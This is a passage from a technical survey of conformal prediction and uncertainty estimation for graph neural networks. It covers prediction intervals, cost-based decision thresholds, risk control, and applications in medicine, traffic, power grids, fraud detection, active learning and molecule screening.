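Xu and colleagues used ten unlinked pairs per link in their main test. At that ratio, a rule that always answers "no link" has 90.9% coverage with one label per set, even though it never finds a link. GLocalCP averaged 1.33 to 1.58 labels per set. Xu and colleagues compared it with versions of RR-GNN and with conformalized link prediction, which Tianyi Zhao, Jian Kang and Lu Cheng proposed in 2024. Those methods averaged 1.36 to 1.86 labels, with coverage between 87% and 94%. Average coverage and set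 size therefore cannot show that any of these methods is useful. The local gap is more informative because the "no link" rule would fail wherever links are common. This gap was at most 0.4 points for GLocalCP and between 3.5 and 10 points for the others.

GLocalCP's advantage shrank when the unlinked pairs were harder to tell from links. On Amazon Computers, its local gap was 92% smaller than the best competitor's with random unlinked pairs, but 59% smaller with pairs that mostly shared a neighbour. Each version of the test had its own calibration pairs, so the results do not show how a threshold calibrated on random pairs would perform on pairs that a recommendation system has already picked as likely links.

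## Prediction intervals for numerical targets

When the target is a number, such as a county's unemployment rate, there is no list of labels to go through, so a method returns an interval. Split conformal prediction still applies, because its proof of coverage uses only the ranks of the scores. The simplest score is the size of the error, $|y-\hat y|$, which gives every node an interval of the same width. Much of the work on graphs starts from quantile regression instead, so that widths can differ between nodes.

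### Quantile regression

The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that the target stays below with probability $\tau$. The 5% and 95% quantiles therefore enclose the middle 90% of the possible values. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978. It fits a prediction $q$ with the pinball loss:

$$\ell_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

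At $\tau=0.95$, the loss is 1.9 for a prediction 2 units too low and 0.1 for one 2 units too high. As $q$ increases, the expected loss changes at the rate $P(Y<q)-\tau$. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the target falls below $q$ with probability $\tau$, which makes $q$ the $\tau$-quantile.

A network with two outputs can learn both ends of an interval this way, but nothing ensures that the interval has the right coverage on new nodes. A flexible network may fit its training values too closely and make the interval too narrow. The two outputs can also cross, with the lower quantile above the upper one.

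### Correcting the quantiles on held-out nodes

Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès added a conformal step in 2019 and called the result conformalized quantile regression. If the network predicts the quantiles $\hat q_{lo}$ and $\hat q_{hi}$, the score of a calibration node is

$$s=\max\bigl(\hat q_{lo}-y,\;y-\hat q_{hi}\bigr).$$

The score is positive if the true value lies outside the predicted range and negative if it lies inside. The threshold $\hat\eta$ is the score at the same rank as before, and the interval for a new node is $[\hat q_{lo}-\hat\eta,\;\hat q_{hi}+\hat\eta]$.

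Suppose a network predicts a 5% quantile of 3.0 and a 95% quantile of 5.0 for a county's unemployment rate. If the true rate is 5.4, the score is 0.4, because the rate is 0.4 above the range. If it is 4.2, the score is −0.8, because the rate is inside the range and 0.8 from the nearer end. With 19 calibration counties and a 90% target, the threshold is again the 18th smallest score. If the three largest scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, and a new county with predicted quantiles of 4.0 and 6.0 gets the interval from 3.5 to 6.5. If the raw ranges had been too wide, the 18th score might have been −0.2, and the interval would have shrunk to 4.2 to 5.8.

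The true value lies in the interval exactly when its score is at or below the threshold, so the theorem for a fixed graph applies unchanged.

### Coverage on seven graphs

Huang and colleagues tested this on two road networks (Anaheim and Chicago), four versions of a map of US counties, and a graph of Twitch users. They trained on half the nodes and set a coverage target of 95%. CF-GNN, their conformal method with a second graph network, covered between 95.0% and 95.7% of the true values on every graph. Monte Carlo dropout covered only 42% to 55%. Plain quantile regression came much closer but missed the target on at least one graph, where it covered 94.3%.

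Dropout failed so badly because its intervals describe the wrong quantity. Huang and colleagues made at least 100 dropout runs of each trained network and took the middle 95% of the predictions. That range reflects how much the prediction varies, but the true value also varies around even a perfect prediction. If the predictions have variance $v$ and the outcome has noise variance $\sigma^2$, and both are normal, the interval covers the truth with probability

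$$P\left(|Z|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. With a standard deviation of 1 for the predictions and 3 for the noise, coverage is 46%. The measured coverage of 42% to 55% is what we would expect if dropout captured only about 8% to 15% of the total variance. More runs would not help, because they only measure the same spread more precisely.

Another baseline supports this explanation. It predicted a mean and a variance for the outcome, and its interval was the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. This method covered 96.7% of outcomes on the graph where quantile regression fell short, although it also missed the target coverage on at least one of the seven graphs.

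### A modest gain from the graph

For numerical targets, CF-GNN trains its second network to shorten the intervals directly. A penalty keeps the new quantiles near the old ones, because the network could otherwise make the "length" negative by letting them cross. These are the average widths with a graph convolutional network at the 95% target:

| Graph | Nodes | Plain conformal | CF-GNN | Change |
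|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaheim | 914 | 2.89 | 2.17 | −25.0% |
| Chicago | 2,176 | 2.05 | 2.04 | −0.5% |
| Education | 3,234 | 2.56 | 2.43 | −5.1% |
| Election | 3,234 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.2% |
| Income | 3,234 | 2.51 | 2.40 | −4.6% |
| Unemployment | 3,234 | 2.72 | 2.43 | −10.8% |
| Twitch | 1,912 | 2.43 | 2.39 | −1.4% |

The average reduction in interval width is 6.7%, or 3.7% without Anaheim, far below the 54% reduction for classification. Even on Anaheim, a correction network that ignored the edges achieved about four fifths of the gain, reducing the width to 2.32. The classification results also had a weak baseline, deterministic APS, whereas the regression baseline, conformalized quantile regression, has no comparable flaw.

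The gain also depends on the network. With GraphSAGE, another common design, the average reduction was only 1.0%, and on Income the correction made the intervals 32% wider. With graph attention networks the average reduction was 17.7%, but much of that came from an unstable result on Chicago, which should be given little weight. The width there fell from 1.95 to 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.93 between runs.

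### Correct on average, too narrow for the hard cases

Suppose that prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the 80% of counties that are easy to predict and 3 for the 20% that are hard. The table compares three ways of reaching 90% coverage. The second starts from predicted quantiles that are half as far apart as they should be and widens every interval by the same amount, as conformalized quantile regression does. The third starts from the same quantiles but widens each interval in proportion to its county's typical error.

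| Method | Easy counties | Hard counties | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width everywhere | ±2.37 | ±2.37 | 98% | 57% |
| Quantiles plus a constant | ±1.85 | ±3.50 | 94% | 76% |
| Quantiles plus a scaled amount | ±1.64 | ±4.93 | 90% | 90% |

All three methods have 90% coverage overall and similar average widths, at 4.7, 4.4 and 4.6. The second method's intervals miss almost a quarter of the hard cases, but it would look like the best of the three if only those two averages were reported.

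On real graphs, low coverage in the worst slice can reveal such a problem. Huang and colleagues found little sign of this on Twitch. With a 95% target, coverage of the plain conformal intervals was at least 94% in the worst slice for each feature the paper reports, including PageRank, for which coverage of the prediction sets on Cora had fallen to 78%. With a 90% target, the lowest coverage was 86%, but these estimates vary by six to nine points between runs.

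Zhang and colleagues found a larger difference when they predicted traffic on individual roads in Chicago. With a 95% target, worst-slice coverage averaged 85% to 89% for a basic conformal score, depending on the type of network, and 93% to 94% for conformalized quantile regression. The quantile-based intervals were also about 15% to 27% narrower, so the basic method had made intervals wider than necessary on some roads.

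### Scaling by the predicted error

RR-GNN, the residual-reweighting method of Zhang and colleagues, adapts the third approach in the example. If $\hat R_i$ is the predicted error of node $i$, the score for a numerical target is

$$s_i=\max\left(\frac{\hat q_{lo,i}-y_i}{|\hat R_i|},\;\frac{y_i-\hat q_{hi,i}}{|\hat R_i|}\right).$$

If $d$ is the threshold, the interval runs from $\hat q_{lo,i}-d|\hat R_i|$ to $\hat q_{hi,i}+d|\hat R_i|$, so the adjustment is proportional to the node's predicted error $|\hat R_i|$.

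The coverage guarantee holds however poor $\hat R_i$ is, but the quality of the interval widths depends on $\hat R_i$, and its training target may be poorly chosen. In the version for roads, the second network learns signed errors with a squared loss. If a road's traffic is equally likely to be 3 units above or below the prediction, its average signed error is zero, so the network could give a very unpredictable road a small adjustment. Learning absolute errors would avoid this, as would dividing by the distance between the two predicted quantiles, a variant that Zhang and colleagues also describe.

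Their results for nodes, again with a graph convolutional network and a 95% target, were as follows:

| Graph | CF-GNN, width | RR-GNN without clusters, width | RR-GNN, width | RR-GNN, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaheim | 2.38 | 2.19 | 2.22 | 95.9% |
| Chicago | 2.05 | 1.69 | 1.58 | 95.4% |
| Education | 2.44 | 2.03 | 1.87 | 95.8% |
| Election | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 95.1% |
| Income | 2.53 | 2.19 | 1.92 | 95.7% |
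| Unemployment | 2.50 | 2.26 | 2.05 | 95.2% |
| Twitch | 2.54 | 2.37 | 2.24 | 95.7% |

RR-GNN's intervals were about 15% narrower than CF-GNN's on average. This comparison is more convincing than the one for classification on Amazon Computers, because the CF-GNN widths are within 10% of those in the original study. Scaling alone accounts for most of the gain. Using separate thresholds for clusters of nodes helped on five graphs but hurt on Anaheim and Election. With GraphSAGE on Twitch, separate thresholds doubled the interval width from 2.50 to 5.05. Small clusters can cause this, but the other networks did not have the same problem on that graph, so the reason is unclear.

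### Learning intervals without a calibration step

Park, Song and Lim (2026), in *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks*, dispense with both quantiles and calibration nodes. Their model, QpiGNN, has one output for the centre of the interval, $\hat y_v$, and another for its half-width, $\hat d_v$. It learns both by minimising

$$\bigl(\hat c-(1-\alpha)\bigr)^2+\hat\ell_{\text{miss}}+\lambda\,\bar w.$$

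Here $\hat c$ is the coverage on the training nodes, $\hat\ell_{\text{miss}}$ is the average distance by which values fall outside their intervals (zero for those inside), and $\bar w$ is the average width.

Minimising this loss generally does not give the target coverage. If we move both ends of an interval outwards by a small $\varepsilon$, the width term rises by $2\lambda\varepsilon$, and the miss term falls by $\varepsilon$ times the probability that the value lies outside the interval. With $\lambda=0.1$, widening reduces the sum of these two terms only while that probability is above 20%. With the default of 0.5, it never does. The squared term pushes coverage towards 90%, but its gradient is zero at 90%. If every width could be set freely, minimising the loss with any $\lambda$ above 0.05 would therefore put coverage below a 90% target. In the experiments, coverage was often well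 above the target, so training probably stopped before the intervals had shrunk to the widths that minimise the loss.

QpiGNN has no finite-sample guarantee of reaching its target. Park and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the target as the graph grows, but they assume that the predicted half-widths converge to the correct ones, which is most of what a user would want proved. Their bound for $N$ nodes also requires independence, and states that with probability $1-\delta$,

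$$\bigl|\hat c-\mathbb{E}[\hat c]\bigr|\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For 1,000 nodes and $\delta=0.05$, measured coverage is within 4.3 percentage points of its expected value, but that expected value could be 60% when the user asked for 90%.

With $\lambda=0.5$ and a 90% target, QpiGNN covered only 59% of the values on Twitch, 51% on Chameleon and 73% on Squirrel. Choosing $\lambda$ separately for each graph raised coverage to between 94% and 96%, but choosing it reliably requires held-out labels, which a conformal method could use for calibration instead. Coverage fell furthest when the test graph differed from the training graph. A model trained on a simple synthetic graph covered only 10% of the values on a Barabási–Albert graph.

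### Comparing coverage and width together

It is easy to improve either coverage or interval width at the expense of the other. In tests by Park and colleagues, an earlier quantile method produced intervals only 0.01 wide on Squirrel, but they covered 22% of the values. A Bayesian network covered 100% of the values on all 19 graphs, but its widths were always between 2.94 and 3.08, which suggests that it had learned almost nothing about how uncertainty differs between graphs. Even a fair method needs wider intervals for higher coverage. On Income, CF-GNN's average width rose from 2.45 at an 80% target to 4.48 at 95%.

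The Winkler score combines the two numbers by adding to the width a penalty of $2/\alpha$ times the distance of any miss. At a 90% target ($\alpha = 0.1$), the interval from 3.5 to 6.5 scores 3.0 if it contains the true value, and 3.0 + 20 × 0.4 = 11.0 if the true value is 6.9. The published scores need checking. For dropout on Education, Park and colleagues report an average width of 0.11, an average error of 0.15 and a Winkler score of 0.14, but by their own formula those widths and errors imply a score of at least 2.0.

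Widths must also be in the same units. Park and colleagues report intervals that are 50% narrower on average than those of competing methods, and their raw widths for QpiGNN are far below those for CF-GNN. But they also report a combined score based on width as a share of the target's range. Dividing out the coverage part of that score gives the approximate shares in the last two columns, with both methods tuned and a 90% target:

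| Graph | QpiGNN, coverage | QpiGNN, raw width | CF-GNN, coverage | CF-GNN, raw width | QpiGNN, share of range | CF-GNN, share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaheim | 93% | 0.40 | 90% | 2.82 | 54% | 69% |
| Chicago | 98% | 0.36 | 91% | 2.26 | 38% | 34% |
| Education | 99% | 0.59 | 90% | 3.10 | 46% | 49% |
| Election | 98% | 0.77 | 91% | 0.94 | 79% | 54% |
| Income | 99% | 0.44 | 91% | 2.92 | 42% | 43% |
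| Unemployment | 100% | 0.73 | 89% | 2.61 | 94% | 35% |
| Twitch | 94% | 0.36 | 89% | 2.34 | 60% | 36% |

The raw widths are evidently on different scales, and accounting for this removes most of QpiGNN's apparent advantage. Its intervals are clearly narrower only on Anaheim. On Unemployment, its intervals span nearly the whole range of the target, so their perfect coverage is of little use. However, QpiGNN's coverage is higher than the level the user requested, and CF-GNN would need wider intervals to match it.

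A user could combine the two approaches by dividing each node's absolute error by QpiGNN's half-width and using the result, $|y_v-\hat y_v|/\hat d_v$, as the conformal score. The threshold then multiplies every half-width by the same factor, above 1 if the intervals cover too little and below 1 if they cover too much. On a fixed graph with randomly chosen calibration nodes, this would restore the coverage guarantee and preserve the intervals' relative widths.

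## Decisions in which a confident error is expensive

How accurate a stated confidence needs to be depends on what someone will do with it and on what a mistake costs.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose that a right action gains $G$, a wrong one loses $C$, and doing nothing has no effect. If the prediction is right with probability $p$, the expected result of acting is $pG-(1-p)C$, which is positive when

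$$p>\frac{C}{C+G}.$$

With $C=9$ and $G=1$, the threshold is 90%. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to each of 100 predictions, so the user acts on all of them. If 95 are right, the user gains 95 − 45 = 50. If only 70 are right, the user loses 270 − 70 = 200. The model's output is the same in both situations, so the user can distinguish them only with labelled cases.

Doing nothing often leads to a loss too. If blocking a legitimate payment costs a bank 1 and letting a fraudulent one through costs 9, then the gain from blocking a fraudulent payment is the 9 the bank avoids losing. The bank should therefore block a payment once the probability of fraud exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

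A wrong probability does harm only if it puts the case on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a model reports 60% when it is right 80% of the time. Its ECE is 20%, but the user correctly does nothing, because 80% is also below the threshold. Another model reports 92% and is right 88% of the time. Its ECE is 4%, but a user who acts on 100 such cases gains 88 from the correct ones and loses 108 on the 12 errors, a net loss of 20.

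### Planning for a quantity

The same reasoning applies when the prediction is a number. Suppose an electricity supplier must buy power in advance, and each unit of shortage costs 9 while each unit of surplus costs 1. These costs are ten times the pinball loss at $\tau=0.9$, so buying the 90% quantile of demand minimizes the expected cost.

If demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the average costs are as follows:

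| Plan | Amount bought | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 100 | 39.9 |
| 90% quantile | 112.8 | 17.5 |
| 90% quantile from a model that puts the standard deviation at 5 | 106.4 | 22.2 |

All three plans use the same mean forecast, so its average error cannot show which plan is best. A two-sided 90% interval is also not enough, because all of its misses could fall on the side where errors do more harm. A one-sided conformal step avoids this by scoring each calibration case as $y-\hat q_{0.9}$, the amount by which the true value exceeds the predicted quantile. Adding the conformal threshold computed from these scores to each new predicted quantile gives an upper limit that holds at least 90% of the time, under the usual conditions.

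### When calibration matters less

If all wrong labels are equally harmful and the user has to choose a label, the most probable one is the best choice, whether its probability is 55% or 95%. Temperature scaling never changes which label is most probable, so it cannot change the decision.

Calibration also matters less when checking a prediction costs little. Suppose a check costs 0.1 and always reveals whether the prediction is right. Checking all 100 cases from the first example costs 10, so the user gains 85 if 95 predictions are right, and still gains 60 instead of taking a loss if the model is overconfident and only 70 are right.

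Finally, some decisions don't require calibrated probabilities. A clinic that sends every patient for the same follow-up scan does so whatever the model's confidence, and an investigator who has time to check exactly 50 accounts needs only a good ranking of all the accounts.

### Abstaining and referring

A model can also abstain and refer a case to a person. *Node Classification With Integrated Reject Option* (2024) distinguishes two approaches. In the cost-based approach, a referral has a fixed cost $d$. If an error costs $C$ and a right answer costs nothing, referral is cheaper when $(1-p)C>d$, which means when

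$$p<1-\frac{d}{C}.$$

With $C=9$ and $d=0.9$, the user refers every case in which the model's confidence is below 90%. The coverage-based approach instead fixes the share of cases that the model must decide, for example the most confident 80%. This share is called coverage, but it is unrelated to coverage in conformal prediction, which is how often a prediction set contains the truth. Fixing the share only requires the model to rank cases well by confidence, which the accuracy-rejection curves for posterior networks measured, but it doesn't limit the error rate among the decided cases. *AbstainGNN* (2026) notes that abstention research has concentrated on computer vision and that little of it covers classifying whole graphs.

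A simple referral rule based on prediction sets is to act when the set has one label and refer the case when it has several. The single-label predictions can be right less often than the coverage rate. With two classes, a set that contains both labels always includes the true one, so if no sets are empty, every miss is in a single-label set. If coverage is 90% and half the sets have one label, only 80% of those single labels are right.

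The gap can be much larger. In *CRC-SGAD*, Bai, Zheng and Zeng (2025) tested prediction sets for detecting anomalies, such as fraudulent reviews, with a 90% target. The table shows their results on a graph of Yelp reviews for a graph convolutional network (GCN) and BWGNN, a network designed to detect anomalies. The middle two columns are calculated from their published rates.

| Network and method | Coverage | Sets with one label | Right among those | Anomalies missed | Normal nodes missed |
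|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, one TPS threshold | 90.0% | 13.2% | 24% | 0.0% | 11.6% |
| GCN, CRC-SGAD | 90.2% | 30.7% | 68% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| BWGNN, one TPS threshold | 90.0% | 75.2% | 87% | 14.7% | 9.2% |
| BWGNN, CRC-SGAD | 90.1% | 68.0% | 85% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

In the first row, three quarters of the single labels are wrong although coverage is exactly on target. All of these errors are normal reviews labelled as anomalies.

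When one class is rare, a coverage guarantee for each class does not ensure that most alarms are correct. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent and that 90% coverage holds for both classes. The prediction sets for 990 legitimate payments may then contain only the label "fraud". Even if 90 fraudulent payments are also correctly flagged this way, only 8% of the 1,080 alarms are real. A user who acts on selected cases has to measure accuracy on a random labelled sample of those cases or use a method such as conformal selection, which controls errors among the selected cases and is used mainly in laboratory testing.

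### Controlling the expected loss

Ordinary conformal prediction treats all misses alike. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to other losses. The user chooses a loss that is never greater than $B$ and a setting $\lambda$ that makes the output more cautious as it increases. For instance, a higher $\lambda$ might add labels to a set. If $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration case $i$, the method picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

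$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The formula assigns the new case the worst possible loss and requires the average loss, including that case, to be at most $\alpha$. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is at most $\alpha$. With a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary conformal prediction. For 19 calibration cases and $\alpha=0.1$, the total calibration loss can be at most 20 × 0.1 − 1 = 1, which allows one miss, as before.

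In a medical example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model failed to mark in an image of the gut. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a 10% limit on this loss. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

The loss could also be an amount of money, but rare large losses require a lot of calibration data. If one missed fraud can cost 10,000 and the user will accept an average loss of 20 per payment, the formula needs at least 499 calibration payments. With exactly 499, the average calibration loss must be zero, and with 4,999 it can be up to 18.

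The proof also requires that more caution never increases the loss on any case. The error rate among decided cases does not satisfy this condition, because referring more cases can remove right answers as well as wrong ones. The user can instead limit the share of all cases that the model decides wrongly. But if that limit is 5% and the model decides only a quarter of the cases, up to 20% of its decisions may be wrong.

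Rare, very large losses can also occur when the average loss is low. Losing 1 every time has the same expected loss as losing 100 once in 100 cases, but only the second might bankrupt a company. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the guarantee to the average of the worst losses, for example the worst 5%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that the original rule can leave part of the permitted risk unused, and gives a less cautious rule that is still valid.

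### Medicine

*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (Pakravan, 2026) reviewed uncertainty methods for brain networks and tested one, Monte Carlo dropout. The data came from brain scans of 74 people with cocaine use disorder and 64 healthy people. Each graph had 48 brain regions as nodes, with edges between regions whose activity was strongly correlated. A graph attention network classified each person into one of the two groups.

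Accuracy was 80%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 12.7%. Among predictions with an average confidence of about 95%, only 87.5% were right. If acting on a wrong prediction loses $C=9$ and acting on a right one gains $G=1$, a clinic would expect to gain about 50 from acting on 100 such predictions but would actually lose 25. Almost all the errors had confidence above 80%, so a rule that referred only cases below 80% would have caught very few of them. Epistemic uncertainty was low for right and wrong predictions alike, so it could not have identified the errors either.

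Predictions with a confidence near 70% were all correct, while some of those near 95% were wrong. A single temperature cannot correct this, because with two classes it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged. The pattern may be due to chance, though, since the reported accuracies imply that each of the five test groups had only 24 people, or 120 in total. Pakravan also used each test group to decide which stage of training to keep, so the 80% is probably too high.

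The study did not measure the consequences of a wrong diagnosis or a referral. Pakravan recommends recalibration and referral but did not test whether they would have improved decisions. Pakravan also warns that differences between hospitals' scanners break exchangeability, so a threshold calibrated at one hospital may not keep its coverage at another.

Conformal risk control suits medical checks in which one kind of error is much worse than the other. *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) applies it to radiotherapy plans, which should have a passing rate of at least 95% when staff compare the planned dose with the measured one. The loss counts only plans whose true passing rate is below 95% but whose whole prediction interval is above it, because staff would wrongly accept those plans. This loss reflects which error is more serious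 but does not quantify the harm it causes.

### Road traffic

Luo and Colombo (2024), in *Conformal Load Prediction with Transductive Graph Autoencoders*, predicted traffic on roads without detectors. Their network gives each junction two vectors, one for roads that start there and one for roads that end there. It predicts the volume of traffic on a road by multiplying the start junction's first vector by the end junction's second. The network's input must include the unmeasured roads, so each gets a placeholder volume, such as the average of the measured roads. For coverage to hold, a city would have to place the detectors used for calibration on randomly chosen roads.

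Luo and Colombo tested the method on 858 road segments in Anaheim and 2,150 in Chicago, with a 95% target:

| Method | Anaheim, coverage | Anaheim, width | Chicago, coverage | Chicago, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression alone | 92.8% | 4.71 | 95.3% | 3.35 |
| Conformal, same width everywhere | 95.5% | 5.78 | 95.2% | 3.57 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 95.4% | 5.22 | 95.2% | 3.36 |
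| Same, scaled by the predicted range | 95.4% | 5.21 | 95.0% | 4.29 |

Every conformal version reached the target. Scaling each adjustment by the distance between the predicted quantiles made almost no difference in Anaheim but widened the intervals by 28% in Chicago.

The guarantee applies to one road at a time, but a driver or dispatcher chooses a whole route. If a route has ten roads and misses are independent, all ten intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time. Luo and Colombo left the use of the intervals in planning to later work and did not measure costs. More recently, *Enhanced Route Planning with Calibrated Uncertainty Set* (2025) uses calibrated sets to plan routes, and *Joint upper-bound coverage and route-choice utility* (2026) evaluates both upper limits and the routes they lead to on two proxy tasks.

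### Power grids

Grid operators check in advance whether the network would survive the loss of any one component. According to *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2025), one US operator, MISO, runs more than 10,000 such checks every five minutes. A graph network could screen the possible outages quickly and leave the doubtful ones to an exact calculation.

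A missed overload is far worse than running an exact calculation. If it is 100,000 times as bad, the operator should skip the calculation only when the probability of an overload is below 1 in 100,000. A conformal threshold at that error rate needs at least 99,999 calibration cases before it can exclude anything, and an ECE of 1% doesn't show whether probabilities that small are accurate. A cautious operator would therefore send most cases to the exact calculation, which removes much of the benefit of screening.

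The same 2025 paper notes that research on graph networks for power flow rarely addresses uncertainty. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) still lists calibrated uncertainty that an operator can act on as an open problem. A related approach looks up similar past cases and abstains when it finds none. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (2026) concludes that such a system is limited more by how many cases its archive covers than by its accuracy on the cases it answers. The battery-storage experiment in *Conformal Risk Training* comes closer to measuring costs because it compares profits, but its method is not specific to graph networks.

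### Fraud

Fraud is rare, so a conformal method can reach its overall coverage target even if its prediction sets leave out the true label for many fraud cases. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Graph Prototype-conditioned Conformal Prediction for Fraud Detection*, compared methods on four datasets with a 95% coverage target, testing on transactions later than those used for calibration. Methods that met the target overall covered only 73% to 93% of fraud cases.

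Separate thresholds for fraudulent and legitimate transactions closed most of the gap, as these results for one financial dataset show:

| Method | Fraud coverage, one threshold | Fraud coverage, separate thresholds | Labels per fraud case, separate | Labels per legitimate case, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPS | 90% | 95% | 1.95 | 1.34 |
| CF-GNN | 89% | 94% | 1.62 | 1.20 |
| NCPNet | 93% | 95% | 1.53 | 1.13 |
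| ProtoCP | – | 96% | 1.26 | 1.09 |

ProtoCP is a newer method than NCPNet for graphs that change over time. It learns typical patterns of fraudulent and legitimate transactions and uses them to select relevant neighbouring transactions. It then raises the non-conformity score of a transaction that differs from those neighbours.

ProtoCP's main advantage is less work for reviewers. If every transaction whose prediction set contains both labels goes to manual review, and no sets are empty, ProtoCP sends 9% of legitimate transactions to review, compared with 13% for NCPNet and 34% for TPS. However, ProtoCP learns its patterns from the calibration transactions and their labels, so the usual coverage guarantee does not apply. It covered 95% to 98% of fraud in tests on four datasets, but coverage could fall when fraudsters change their methods.

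CRC-SGAD lets the user set separate limits for missed anomalies and false alarms. When Bai and colleagues lowered the limit on missed anomalies in the Yelp graph from 10% to 5%, the measured rate fell from 10.0% to 4.8%. The share of all nodes with a single, correct label also fell, from 59% to 44%, so halving the misses would require checking many more nodes. Bai and colleagues write that both error rates are below 1%, but their tables show rates close to the 10% limits.

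Both fraud studies describe errors as costly, but they report only error rates and set sizes, not costs. A bank could estimate the total cost from these rates if it knew how much each review, blocked customer and missed fraud cost.

### Choosing which nodes to label

Labels are expensive too, and an uncertainty score might help choose which nodes to label, a task called active learning. In *Uncertainty for Active Learning on Graphs*, Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) started with one labelled node per class, added one label at a time and retrained the network after each. For each graph, the table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over the whole process, when nodes were chosen at random and when the node with the highest epistemic uncertainty (for the GCN, the highest energy) was chosen.

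| Model | CoraML, random | CoraML, uncertain | PubMed, random | PubMed, uncertain | Amazon Photos, random | Amazon Photos, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 62.5 | 64.0 | 61.6 | 59.6 | 79.1 | 74.7 |
| Ensemble | 63.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 63.7 | 82.2 | 84.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64.9 | 59.2 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 80.3 | 72.4 |
| Graph Posterior Network | 56.5 | 54.8 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 62.8 | 54.8 |

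No existing score reliably beat random choice. The ensemble came closest. The Graph Posterior Network did worse than random on all three graphs, even though its evidence counts detect unfamiliar nodes well. An unusual node's label doesn't necessarily provide much information about other nodes.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues also worked out what a useful score would measure. Suppose a node's true label has a probability of 0.5 given the known labels and 0.95 given the labels of all other nodes. They define its epistemic uncertainty as the ratio of the two, 1.9. By Bayes' rule,

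$$\frac{P(y_i\mid\text{known},\text{rest})}{P(y_i\mid\text{known})}=\frac{P(\text{rest}\mid\text{known},y_i)}{P(\text{rest}\mid\text{known})},$$

where "known" stands for the labels already bought and "rest" for the true labels of the other unlabelled nodes. Buying this label therefore makes the correct labelling of the rest 1.9 times as probable. If the probability stays at 0.5 even when all the other labels are known, the ratio is 1 and the label tells us nothing about the other nodes. In simulated graphs, where the exact ratio is available, choosing the node with the highest ratio clearly beat random choice.

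On real graphs the ratio depends on unknown labels, so Fuchsgruber and colleagues approximated it with the network's own predictions. One approximation reached an average accuracy of 71.5% on CoraML, 64.4% on PubMed and 85.5% on Amazon Photos, beating every existing uncertainty score in the comparison. But on PubMed, APPNP reached 64.6% when the nodes to label were chosen at random, so a better network helped as much as a better choice of nodes. To choose each node, the approximation trains a new classifier for every pair of unlabelled node and possible class. On CoraML, that is about 21,000 classifiers for one label, which makes sense only if labels cost far more than computing time.

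Labels bought this way can train the network but cannot set a conformal threshold, which still needs a random sample.

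## Choosing which molecules and materials to test

A graph network can score millions of molecules, but a laboratory can synthesise or simulate only a few, so chemists use the scores to draw up a shortlist. They test only the molecules with the highest scores, which are also the most likely to be too high.

### Why the best-looking candidates disappoint

Suppose the activities of the molecules in a large library are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The network's errors also have a standard deviation of 1, average zero and do not depend on the true activity. The 90% interval for each molecule is the prediction plus or minus 1.64. If a chemist picks the top 1% of predictions, the results are:

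| | Whole library | Top 1% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Average true activity | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Intervals that contain the truth | 90% | 37% |

The chosen molecules exceed the average by only half as much as predicted. A molecule can reach the top 1% of predictions by being active or by having a large positive error, and here the two contribute equally. Halving every prediction's distance from the average of 5 would remove the bias without changing the ranking. But the right correction depends on the size of the errors, which are often larger for unfamiliar molecules.

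Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, demonstrated the problem on 41,127 molecules that laboratories had screened against HIV, about 3% of which were active. They picked every test molecule whose 90% conformal set contained only the label "active". The sets met their coverage target, yet about 80% of the picks were inactive. As in the fraudulent payments example, errors on the common class outnumbered correct picks from the rare one. Even with a 99% target, more than 35% of the picks were inactive.

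### New chemical families

Here each molecule is a separate graph, and molecules do not exchange messages, so a new molecule cannot change the scores of the calibration molecules the way a new paper can in a citation network. Exchangeability depends only on how the molecules were chosen. It holds if the calibration and test molecules are random draws from one library, but fails if chemists calibrate on familiar compounds and then test compounds from a new family.

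Researchers use a scaffold split to imitate a new family of molecules. A molecule's scaffold consists of its rings and the chains that link them. The split puts all molecules with the same scaffold in the same set, so the test molecules have scaffolds that are absent from the training set.

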